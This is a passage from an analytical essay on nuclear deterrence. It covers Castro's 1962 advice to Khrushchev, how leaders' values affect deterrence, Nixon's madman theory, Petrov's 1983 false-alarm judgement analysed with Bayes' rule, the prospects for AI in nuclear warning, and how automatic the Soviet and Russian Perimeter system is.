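The Russian text differs somewhat from the Spanish. In the Wilson Center's English version of the Russian, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), an attack would be the right moment for "considering" the elimination of the danger, which is, if anything, milder than the Spanish. The proposal is still conditional on an attack, so mistranslation cannot explain much of the quarrel. Castro proposed using nuclear weapons first, but in response to an invasion. NATO's plans for defending Western Europe also relied on using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defence failed, so the proposal alone doesn't show that Castro cared unusually little about survival.

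### What Castro expected and what he valued

Better evidence comes from what Castro thought would happen to Cuba. In a letter of 31 October, he told Khrushchev that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them and still had not asked him to withdraw the missiles or yield. He repeated the point in January 1992, at a Havana conference of American, Soviet and Cuban participants in the crisis. He said he had been certain that an invasion would lead to nuclear war, and that everybody in Cuba was resigned to the fate that "we would disappear". *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, on dwkcommentaries, quotes at length from *Cuba on the Brink*, an account of the conference by James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch.

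In *Castro's Big Nuclear Secret*, Craig Comstock retells the account of Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, who was at the conference. McNamara asked Castro whether he had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what would then have happened to Cuba. Castro said that he had known, had in fact recommended using them, and had expected Cuba to be totally destroyed. He added that McNamara and Kennedy would have done the same in his place. McNamara answered that he hoped to God they would not have.

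Castro's advice makes sense even for someone who puts a very high value on Cuban lives, or in the notation of the earlier sections has a very large L, if he believes he is doomed either way. Suppose a government with his beliefs had controlled the missiles, and that it put the chance of an enemy nuclear attack, r, at 0.95 and the chance of retaliation for its own strike, q, at 0.9. Either would destroy the country, which counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is then 950 from waiting and 900 from striking, so striking looks better even if it gains nothing. Castro gave a version of this argument in the letter of 31 October, where he wrote that an aggressor allowed to choose when to use nuclear weapons would have a considerable initial advantage.

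This calculation leaves out a third choice, which was to give up the missiles before any invasion began. Khrushchev did this, and Castro opposed it, partly because he did not believe it would make Cuba safe. In memoirs quoted by dwkcommentaries, Khrushchev recalled that Castro expected the United States to break its promise and invade once the missiles were gone. Humiliation also played a part. In his *Remarks during a Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1992), Castro recalled that news of the settlement caused profound indignation in Cuba and no relief. He had hesitated to accept the missiles because they would make Cuba look like a Soviet base and damage the revolution's image in Latin America, not because they would put Cuba in danger. He accepted them mainly because he thought they would strengthen the socialist bloc.

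Castro was still open to a bargain. He told the conference that Khrushchev need only have asked whether he would agree to a withdrawal in return for satisfactory guarantees. On 28 October, while still defending his right to fire on American aircraft, he ordered Cuban anti-aircraft batteries to hold fire during the negotiations. In 2010, when the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him about his advice to Khrushchev, he said that it had not been worth it. If he valued anything above survival in 1962, it was probably the revolution's independence and honour. An offer that protected these might have persuaded him, even though a threat to Cuban cities did not.

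Castro's 1992 statements also deserve some skepticism, because he was describing how bravely his country had faced death, thirty years later and in front of his former enemies. The letter of 31 October is better evidence because he wrote it within days of the crisis, although by then the danger had passed and he was angry with Khrushchev.

### Who controlled the weapons

Castro could only give advice, because Soviet officers held the missiles and warheads, as Khrushchev assured Kennedy during the crisis, and they took their orders from Moscow. Kennedy accordingly directed his deterrent threat at the Soviet Union. In his speech of 22 October he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack and would retaliate against the Soviet Union. Khrushchev's L was therefore the one that mattered, and he valued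 his country's survival enough to accept some humiliation to secure it.

Castro's letter may have worked against its purpose. Blight, Allyn and Welch thought he wrote it to strengthen Khrushchev's resolve. In their view, Khrushchev instead took it as a warning of an imminent attack and as proof of Castro's recklessness, which pushed him towards a settlement. At most, the letter hurried him, since he had already offered Kennedy a deal on 26 October.

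Moscow had less secure control over the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had brought to Cuba to use against an invasion. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) reports that McNamara told Kennedy there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians on the island, when there were 43,000 armed troops. Some of these troops were within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantánamo Bay with nuclear cruise missiles. On 27 October Moscow repeated an order not to use such weapons without its approval, so keeping them unused in an invasion would have depended on officers obeying that order under attack.

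These weapons could do little to deter an invasion because most of the Americans who favoured one did not believe they existed. According to a participant's account in the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001), most of Kennedy's military and civilian advisers recommended an attack only because they thought there were no warheads in Cuba. Castro had urged Khrushchev in August to announce the deployment, but Khrushchev had refused.

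### What a leader may want to preserve

A leader may want to preserve his own life, his regime, the population, a cause or his reputation, and retaliation threatens each of these to a different degree. The table gives invented values for three leaders, each considering an attack with a gain (G) of 10.

| What the leader values | Loss to a leader devoted to his country | Loss to a tyrant with a deep bunker | Loss to a dying leader devoted to a cause |
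|---|---|---|---|
| His own life | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| His regime | 100 | 300 | 10 |
| The population | 700 | 20 | 20 |
| His cause | 50 | 30 | −60 |
| His reputation | 50 | 10 | −20 |
| **Total loss (L)** | **1,000** | **400** | **−48** |
| **Chance of retaliation needed to deter** | **over 1%** | **over 2.5%** | **none is enough** |

The tyrant cares almost nothing for his people but is nearly as easy to deter as the patriot, because he expects retaliation to end his rule. Threatening to kill millions of civilians but leave him in power would barely deter him, since he would lose at most 20 of his 400 points. American planners reasoned this way about Soviet leaders. Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1980, put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership, its means of control and its armed forces. But a leader who thinks the enemy plans to kill him has more reason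 to fear waiting in a crisis, and killing him may remove the only person able to end the war.

A cause or a reputation can have a negative value in the table because a leader may think destruction would serve it. He might expect to be remembered as a martyr, or believe that destroying the enemy is worth the destruction of his own country. Making retaliation more certain would then make the attack more attractive to him.

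For most leaders, though, a cause or a reputation affects how bad backing down seems more than it affects L. Castro does not seem to have thought Cuba's destruction would help the revolution, but he would not ask Khrushchev to yield in order to prevent it. Such a leader may never start a war for gain but may still refuse every concession that could stop one.

### How often leaders want to survive

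In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) argues that the fate of the planet rests on a collective delusion that leaders are rational and intent on preserving their states and their own lives. She allows that this belief may be mostly accurate most of the time, but worries about exceptions such as suicide bombers, who value an ideal above their own lives. She also thinks a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of everyone else dying with him.

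McDermott is especially worried about personalist regimes, in which one leader faces few constraints from institutions or public opinion. Such leaders choose advisers for loyalty, and the advisers are often too frightened to contradict them, which makes overconfidence worse. Leaders also get almost no practice at nuclear crises, whereas weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right.

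Overconfidence is a different problem from not wanting to live. A leader who assumes that the enemy cannot retaliate, another of McDermott's examples, has set q too low. Better evidence about the enemy's forces might correct him, if anyone dared to show it to him. But the dying narcissist may already know exactly what will happen. Most of McDermott's psychological evidence concerns misjudgments such as overconfidence, and her cases of leaders who do not want to live are hypothetical. Suicide bombers are a poor guide to how heads of government would behave, because people who have spent decades winning and keeping power are usually attached to it.

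A dying leader would also need others to carry out his order. Hitler is the clearest case of a modern leader who was ready to destroy his country along with himself. In March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, transport and supplies, and told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that the nation had proved the weaker and need not be preserved. Speer and many officials and commanders wanted to go on living, and they prevented much of the damage by obstructing the order. They had weeks to do so, but a nuclear launch takes minutes.

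### The dispute over Iran

The historian Bernard Lewis made the best-known claim that a particular government could not be deterred. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in August 2006, he argued that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and his circle believed that the final struggle between good and evil had begun. For people with this mindset, Lewis wrote, mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement". He suggested that Iran might be planning something for 22 August of that year, a significant date in the Islamic calendar, but no attack took place that day.

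Andrew Grotto, then an analyst at the Center for American Progress, answered this argument in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). He pointed out that no government was known to have deliberately brought about its own destruction, so anyone who expected Iran to be the first should have very strong evidence. He found that the evidence consisted largely of rhetoric and of assertions by people who cited one another, while in practice Iran's government weighed the consequences of its actions and backed away from dangers to its rule. In 1988, for example, its supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, though he compared doing so to drinking poison.

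The war with Iraq also provides the best evidence for Lewis. Iran sent waves of poorly trained volunteers, some of them boys, against Iraqi positions and celebrated the dead as martyrs. But Iran's government sacrificed other people's lives and then made peace when its own survival was in doubt, which makes it more like the tyrant in the table than the dying leader.

Iran's later behaviour mostly supports Grotto. After the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, and again after it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at American bases but gave enough warning to limit casualties. This is some evidence that it wanted to avoid a larger war. It is weaker evidence about what Iran would do if its rulers expected to be overthrown regardless, a possibility that became harder to dismiss after the killing of Iran's leader in 2026. Iran also had no nuclear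 weapons during any of these episodes, so its caution may have come partly from weakness.

### Pretending to be irrational

A leader who wants to live may gain by pretending to be indifferent to destruction, if leaders who seem indifferent are hard to threaten. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon called this his "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that his hatred of communism might drive him to do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons.

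In October 1969, Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world, and nuclear-armed bombers flew patrols over the Arctic. He wanted the Soviet government to notice, worry about what he might do in Vietnam, and press Hanoi to make concessions. Soviet intelligence seems to have detected the activity, but Hanoi made no concessions. Most of the American commanders who carried out the orders did not know the purpose of the alert, which increased the danger of an accident. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003).

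American military advisers returned to the idea after the Cold War. *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence*, a 1995 paper by an advisory group to US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, warned against portraying the United States as "too fully rational and cool-headed". The paper said it could help if some elements appeared potentially out of control. It recommended that the country give the impression that it might become "irrational and vindictive" if an enemy attacked its vital interests, and that it find out what each adversary valued most and threaten that.

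In the deterrence condition, threatening what an enemy values raises L, while appearing vindictive raises q, because the enemy no longer expects the government to calculate coolly that retaliation is pointless. Appearing vindictive is riskier because an enemy who thinks a government is out of control may also raise r, his estimate of the chance that it will attack him for no good reason. It also makes the government's promises less believable, so the enemy has less reason to give way.

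In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus compared leaders with and without reputations for madness and found that such a reputation hurts general deterrence, meaning that other states are more likely to challenge the leader. In crises it was sometimes harmful too, but could help under certain conditions. Her earlier case studies, which included Hitler, Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein, suggested that it helps most when others think a leader is extreme about one issue and normal otherwise. Others can still trust such a leader to stop once he gets what he wants on that issue.

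Joshua Schwartz's five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) produced a somewhat more favourable result. Perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign opponents but reduced his support at home, which could cancel the benefit. The survey respondents, however, were not deciding whether to risk a war. McManus's data have a different limitation, since leaders did not receive their reputations at random. A leader may look mad because he is already in trouble, and then lose for other reasons.

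### How little the record can show

No leader of a nuclear-armed state has yet chosen national suicide. Suppose that roughly 80 people have had the authority to order a nuclear launch since 1945. If each had a 3% chance of making that choice while in office, there would still be about a 9% chance that none did. The record is therefore evidence that leaders who would make it are rare, but it is not enough to establish that the chance is negligible.

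Most of the 80 never had to choose between defeat and general destruction. If only five faced that choice, and each had a 20% chance of choosing destruction, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of them chose it.

These leaders are also not a random sample. Building nuclear weapons takes years of organised effort, and governments bent on self-destruction may not last that long. Other states try to keep the weapons away from leaders they consider reckless. Castro is not among the 80 because Khrushchev never gave him control of the missiles.

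## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely showed five American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, and people who want to keep humans in nuclear command and control often cite his decision. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no power to order a launch, so the case is mainly evidence about how well a person can assess warnings.

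### The night in the bunker

Petrov commanded the night watch at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites. These satellites monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. Petrov was an engineer and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, had helped build the warning system.

Shortly after midnight the computers showed one launch, then four more within minutes. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper that interviewed Petrov, describes some 120 technicians and officers jumping up and looking towards his post. He told them over the intercom to sit down and work. More than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, and he had less than ten minutes to assess it.

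Petrov's instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. They would tell the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. All this had to happen in the 25 minutes or so before the missiles would have landed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by automated systems, quotes Petrov's recollection that there was "no rule about how long we were allowed to think" before reporting, although everyone knew that delay left the leadership less time.

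Petrov had three reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, because it would have to destroy the Soviet means of retaliation, and five could not do that. He did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground-based radars also detected nothing, even after several minutes. They could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so this meant little at first, but it became stronger evidence of a false alarm as time passed.

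Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites followed long, elliptical orbits and viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle. That night, the reflected light lined up with this view and produced sensor readings like those of rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers corrected the fault by comparing the data with data from a satellite in a different orbit.

### What Petrov told his superiors

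Accounts differ on what, if anything, Petrov reported. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, writes that he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command and did not. An article held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also says he decided not to notify his superiors. But NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says he flagged the incident as a false alarm, and according to the AI Incident Database, he reported a computer malfunction.

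The last version is the most likely. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and he is the best witness to his own phone call. The other accounts are right that he did not report an attack. If he reported a malfunction, he used the discretion that an assessing officer needs and was less of a rebel than many retellings suggest.

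The evidence is still thin. The story became public only in the 1990s, and it rests largely on the memories of Petrov and his commander, General Yuri Votintsev. Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him and promised a reward, but that he was then reprimanded for not filling in the log. He thought a reward would have obliged his superiors to punish the influential scientists who had designed the system.

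### The inference as a calculation

A calculation shows why a reliable warning system can give an alarm that is probably false. Suppose the chance of an American attack during a 12-hour watch is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one watch in 1,000. These numbers, like the others in this section's calculations, are illustrative.

In 100 million watches there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. There would also be about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so an alarm implies about a 1% chance of attack.

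The small number of missiles reported makes a real attack less likely. If the probability of a report of only five is 0.02 in a real attack and 0.5 in a false alarm, about 20 of the 990 real alarms would show five missiles, compared with about 50,000 of the false ones. The chance of attack then falls to about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood of the evidence in an attack ÷ its likelihood in a false alarm)

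The same rule applies when radars detect nothing. Suppose that by a late stage of the missiles' flight, radars would miss a real attack only 5% of the time, and that they would always show nothing in a false alarm. Detecting nothing at that stage then divides the odds of a real attack by 20. The table repeats the calculation for three starting estimates.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After a count of only five | After the radars stay silent |
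|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 29% | 2% |

The starting estimate of the chance of attack matters a great deal, and it was open to dispute in 1983. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and NATO was about to station new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the period by Benjamin Fischer, nevertheless judges that Western fears of war were exaggerated, since the superpowers were not in a crisis likely to become a full nuclear war. Soviet leaders may have disagreed. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. A leader who initially put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 would have believed the alarm, and would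 still have put the chance at 29% after hearing about the count.

The 30 computer checks were much weaker evidence of an attack than 30 independent checks would have been. If they all processed the same satellite signal, a glint of sunlight that passed one could pass them all. Had each check independently doubled the odds of an attack, together they would have multiplied the odds by about a billion, and Petrov's doubts would have been unreasonable.

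### What a fixed rule would have done

The Soviet Union would have started a nuclear war that night if its rule had been to retaliate whenever the satellites showed a launch and the computers confirmed it. With one false alarm per 1,000 watches, such a rule would start a nuclear war about once every 16 months.

A rule to launch only if at least 50 missiles were detected would have prevented a launch in 1983 but not in 1979. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet attack entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The display looked as a real first strike should look, so Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have supported the alarm. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

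Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack would have prevented a launch on both occasions. However, this safeguard leaves less time to respond, because radars detect missiles late in their flight. An enemy could also attack the radars first.

Sometimes the useful evidence comes from outside the warning system. *Salvific User Error*, a 2026 article in IISS's *Survival* by Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, describes one such case and is quoted at length by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland indicated a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after picking up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. NORAD officers asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States unlikely.

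### What a machine would need

A computer of 1983 could easily have done the arithmetic in the table. To reason as Petrov did, it would also have needed:

- an estimate of the chance of attack that changed with political events;
- a description of what a real attack would look like;
- some way to recognise that repeated checks of one signal are not independent evidence;
- an allowance for faults that nobody had foreseen;
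- permission to wait for more evidence.

The allowance for unforeseen faults is probably the hardest to build into a program. Petrov knew nothing about the clouds. He only had to take seriously the possibility that the system was wrong in some way he could not name. A program that checks only for known faults will rule them out one by one and then report that the attack is real.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) compares two ways to build such a program. A rules-based system follows the same logic every time, so people can inspect and reproduce its decisions, but it would also repeat its mistake whenever sunlight produced the same false signal. A neural network learns patterns from data and might cope better with unusual cases, but its operators may be unable to explain or reproduce its decisions.

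There are few nuclear crises to learn from, and secrecy reduces the number further. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, points out that known close calls are only a fraction of those that may have occurred, since many may remain secret. A system that learned only from the known cases could give biased advice without any sign that data were missing.

Human officers have the same shortage of experience. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack, and his assumption that one would involve many missiles came from his training. Programmers could have given a machine the same assumption, and it might have been wrong in either case, because an enemy might open with a few missiles aimed at command centres. If the probability of a real attack starting this small were 0.3 instead of 0.02, the count of five missiles would have reduced the chance of attack only from 1% to 0.6%.

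AI might instead help prevent false alarms. Zatsepina cites the argument that advanced systems could make detection more reliable, although she expects AI to be destabilising on balance. *AI Nuclear Winter or AI That Saves Humanity?* also raises the possibility that AI could prevent an accidental launch by supporting rational judgement when emotion and faulty inference distort it.

Better detection, however, would make the remaining false alarms harder to dismiss. If false alarms fell from one watch in 1,000 to one in 100,000, there would be one every 137 years on average, and an alarm would mean about a 50% chance of attack. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, though the total danger would probably fall.

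### How close the world came to war

People usually take Petrov's story to show that a human saved the world from a machine. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, for example, warns that military AI is removing the margin for human judgment that prevented catastrophe in 1983. Whether Petrov's judgment prevented a catastrophe depends partly on what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

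Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, writes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that another officer would probably have picked up the phone and started a nuclear war. It is plausible that another officer would have reported an attack, but much less certain that war would have followed. The warning headquarters, the General Staff and Andropov all stood between the phone call and a launch, and the radars would still have shown nothing.

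In 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons based on evidence from a single system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, and checks further up the chain of command can fail together if each person relies on the assessment from below. If another officer had an 80% chance of reporting an attack, and such a report had a 5% chance of leading to a launch, the risk of war would have been 4%, which is extremely high for one night.

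Petrov himself was modest. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," he said in 2004, as Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* records.

Weiner also challenges the broader belief that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that cooler heads prevail and safeguards work in an emergency. Following the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, she argues that luck may explain much of the record. This is hard to rule out because the only near misses available to study are those that ended well. If ten serious false alarms each had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten ended safely. If each had a 10% chance, there would still be about a 35% chance. After ten safe endings, the record would contain the same ten accounts of people preventing a war, whichever risk was correct.

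Near-miss stories are also biased against machines, because a false alarm becomes famous only after the equipment has failed and a person has caught the mistake. If Oko's software had recognised the reflected sunlight and discarded it, the incident would not have become famous. The record therefore cannot show whether people are better than machines at assessing warnings.

### Misread warnings and automation bias

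People also mistake harmless events for threats. On 1 September 1983, the Soviet Air Defence Forces, in which Petrov also served, shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet commanders took it for a spy plane. Weiner lists several biases that can produce such errors. People judge a situation by its resemblance to a familiar one or by whatever comes easily to mind, and they explain an opponent's actions by his character instead of his circumstances.

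Automation bias can also keep human operators from exercising any judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews trusted it, although they could have held fire.

Suppose a warning officer would recognise 95% of false alarms if he checked them, but he checks only one in five. He then stops 19% of false alarms and passes the other 81% to his superiors with his endorsement. They may trust these warnings more than they would trust the computer alone.

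Petrov was unusually well placed to resist automation bias because he knew the system and its weaknesses. Horowitz (2026) expects this bias to become less likely as users gain knowledge and experience of AI. A speaker in the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising at first and perhaps stabilising later, once people understand what algorithms can and cannot do.

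This may be too hopeful for nuclear warning. Users learn when to distrust a system by seeing it fail, and a good warning system rarely fails, so an officer who has watched one work perfectly for twenty years has had no practice at doubting it. AI could also make checking harder by producing more material than anyone can absorb in a crisis. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes this danger and how AI can amplify human blind spots.

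### Judgement and reluctance to kill

To prevent a mistaken launch in 1983, the decision-maker had to judge the evidence well and also care about not killing people by mistake.

Let p be the chance that an attack is real, B the benefit of launching before the enemy's missiles arrive, and C the harm of starting a war by mistake. Launching on warning then makes sense only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The benefit of retaliating, B, may be small, since retaliation cannot save the cities under attack. If B is 50 and the harm from a mistaken launch, C, is 1,000, the probability of an attack, p, has to exceed 95% to justify a launch. But if C is zero, any chance of attack justifies one. A machine that correctly estimated the chance at 0.04%, but gave no weight to the harm of a mistaken war, would have launched.

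It is hard to tell how much each quality contributed to Petrov's decision. His stated reasons mostly concern evidence. But he later called his judgement a 50-50 guess at best, and with odds like that, the evidence alone would hardly justify telling headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. A strong wish to avoid causing a war may have been decisive. RFE/RL quotes him as saying "I didn't want to make a mistake", which fits either explanation.

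A machine could imitate reluctance if its designers gave C a high value, whether or not it felt anything. But they would have to choose that value in advance, and the machine would apply it even when they would have changed their minds. Human reluctance is not dependable either. Weiner notes that a majority of Americans favour eliminating nuclear weapons but also support using them in specific contexts. Slovic's research on "psychic numbing" has found that people's concern often fails to grow with the number of lives at stake.

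After a real attack, p is 1, so the harm from a mistake no longer enters the comparison. A person might still refuse to kill millions of people for no benefit. Kahn's Doomsday Machine was supposed to eliminate this kind of hesitation. Designers could program a machine to hesitate in the same way, but a government that wanted certain retaliation would have no reason to install it. Petrov's case is no evidence of how people would behave after a real attack, because none had taken place.

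Orlando treats judgement and moral restraint as parts of the same human advantage. The "user error" of his title is the human departure from procedure that prevented disaster, and he argues that doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable. He wants AI to assist with intelligence and analysis but never to decide on a launch. He argues partly that small departures from routine can make AI fail, as CAPTCHA tests on websites show, and that GPT-4 could not explain its own reasoning. This evidence is weak, because software can now pass many CAPTCHAs and GPT-4 dates from 2023. But assigning a value to millions of lives is difficult however capable the software is.

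Orlando also doubts that any ban on AI launch decisions could be enforced with certainty. In the passages RTVI quotes, he finds some consolation in this, because attackers who suspect that an AI may retaliate without conscience or hesitation will be less likely to attack. He compares this to a modified version of Nixon's madman theory. But an enemy who thinks the AI might mistake sunlight for missiles also has a new reason to strike first.

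## The Soviet and Russian Perimeter system

Perimeter is a Soviet and now Russian system for ordering a nuclear launch after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. It entered service in 1985 and still exists. The better evidence indicates that a person has to give the order to launch, although Western writers often call the system the Dead Hand and compare it to Kahn's Doomsday Machine.

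### Why the Soviet Union built it

By the 1970s each superpower had too many missiles for an enemy to count on destroying them all, and planners began to worry more about decapitation. Brown and Lewis write in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that the Soviet government was much more concerned about this than the American government was.

Some Soviet leaders also dreaded the decision itself. In a 1972 exercise, they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. A general present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when he had to push a button, and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) retell the story in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in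 1984 and 1985, spent most of his time in office in hospital. In *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper that draws heavily on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, Beudot argues that Perimeter took some of the burden off such leaders. It also covered the period between a leader's death and his successor taking over.

Beudot mentions another fear, that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow six minutes after launch. The Soviet government approved Perimeter's development in 1974, and NATO did not station the Pershing II until late 1983. The missile may have made the last years of development more urgent, but it was not the reason for the original decision.

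The dates of the tests are less certain. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, dates the flight tests to between 1979 and 1986 and lists seven launches, six of them fully successful. Beudot, following Hoffman, dates the first test to 1984. Both could be right if the 1984 test was the first of the whole chain, from the order to the launch of a second missile, but the wiki is a weak source. The date the system entered service is better supported, since Hoffman and the Russian government's newspaper both give 1985.

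### From the preliminary command to the launch

Perimeter is one part of a larger command system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, gives the fullest description. If an attack destroyed the leadership, retaliation would go through these steps:

1. In a crisis, or after a warning of incoming missiles, the supreme commander issues a "preliminary command". This connects the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass through it. He can also authorise the central or a reserve command post to retaliate without him. No missile launches at this point.
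2. The command posts wait for a launch order. If the supreme commander is alive and in contact, the decision remains his.
3. Equipment checks whether contact with him has failed, and sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. If contact has failed, the sensors have recorded explosions and the supreme commander has given his authorisation, officers at the command post can order a launch with their own codes.
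5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. The surviving missiles in silos launch automatically, even if their crews are dead.

In Hoffman's account, the officers sit in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes a 2009 radio interview in which Hoffman said that a leader unsure whether missiles were really coming could press a button that meant "I delegate this to somebody else." A 2009 account on the American political blog Daily Kos puts three or four officers in the bunker with a short checklist. They had to confirm that the system was on, that the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were dead, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Daily Kos places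 the bunker in a small town outside Moscow, while Beudot places it in the Urals.

The automatic launch from the silos bypassed the missile crews, who had been another point of failure. During exercises with the older Signal command system, many officers who received a launch order tried to telephone headquarters to confirm it, but after a real attack there might have been nobody to answer.

Russia has replaced the command rockets several times. According to *Judgement Day*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the first was based on a silo missile, and later ones, called Gorn and Sirena, were based on mobile missiles, which are harder to find. A deputy defence minister said in 2019 that a newer mobile version, Sirena-M, was coming, and the ministry planned to have it in service by 2025.

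### Where a human decision remains

For years, many Western experts described Perimeter as fully automatic. According to a 1993 New York Times account that The War Zone quotes, officials would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with the top commanders broke down, the system would signal the command rockets without further human approval.

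Russian state media still describe it this way. In *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Esina (2026) writes that an artificial intelligence program decides whether to launch the command rockets. In her account, the program can infer from seismic shocks and radiation that Russia is under nuclear attack and act without an order from the defence ministry. Leaders can also start it on a timer, so that it acts unless someone switches it off in time.

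Esina gives no source for her claim about artificial intelligence. She quotes one developer, named as Vladimir Yarynin. This appears to be a garbled reference to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter and described the system as including people.

| Stage | Fully automatic accounts | Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling retaliation | Leaders switch the system on, or it runs continuously | The supreme commander authorises it |
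| Confirming the attack | Sensors and computers | Sensors and computers, with officers reading the results |
| Ordering the command rockets to launch | A computer | Officers at a command post |
| Launching the silo missiles | A radio signal | A radio signal |

Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig are not independent sources. Hoffman relied on Yarynich, and the chapter in Podvig's book, which warns that almost no information is public, also drew on Yarynich's work. Podvig has since added separate evidence, an internal Communist Party document from 1985. Podvig (2026), *Is the Dead Hand back?*, says it contains a complaint that a proposal for an automatic mode had received too little attention. Nobody would have written this if the system had already been running automatically. Even under the proposal, leaders would have switched to the automatic mode only in a crisis, presumably after telling the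 enemy.

The timer Esina describes was part of an early design. Once someone activated the system, it would have launched the command rockets unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The designers abandoned this plan because they feared they might be unable to stop the process.

Podvig's statements about whether Perimeter could respond automatically are not entirely consistent. In 2006 he wrote that it "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'" (The Insider, *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*, 2026). In 2026 he accepted that the command system could already work automatically in the 1980s. The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union had the technical means for an automatic response but did not use them. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether that was still true, since the same equipment can work with or without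 an officer.

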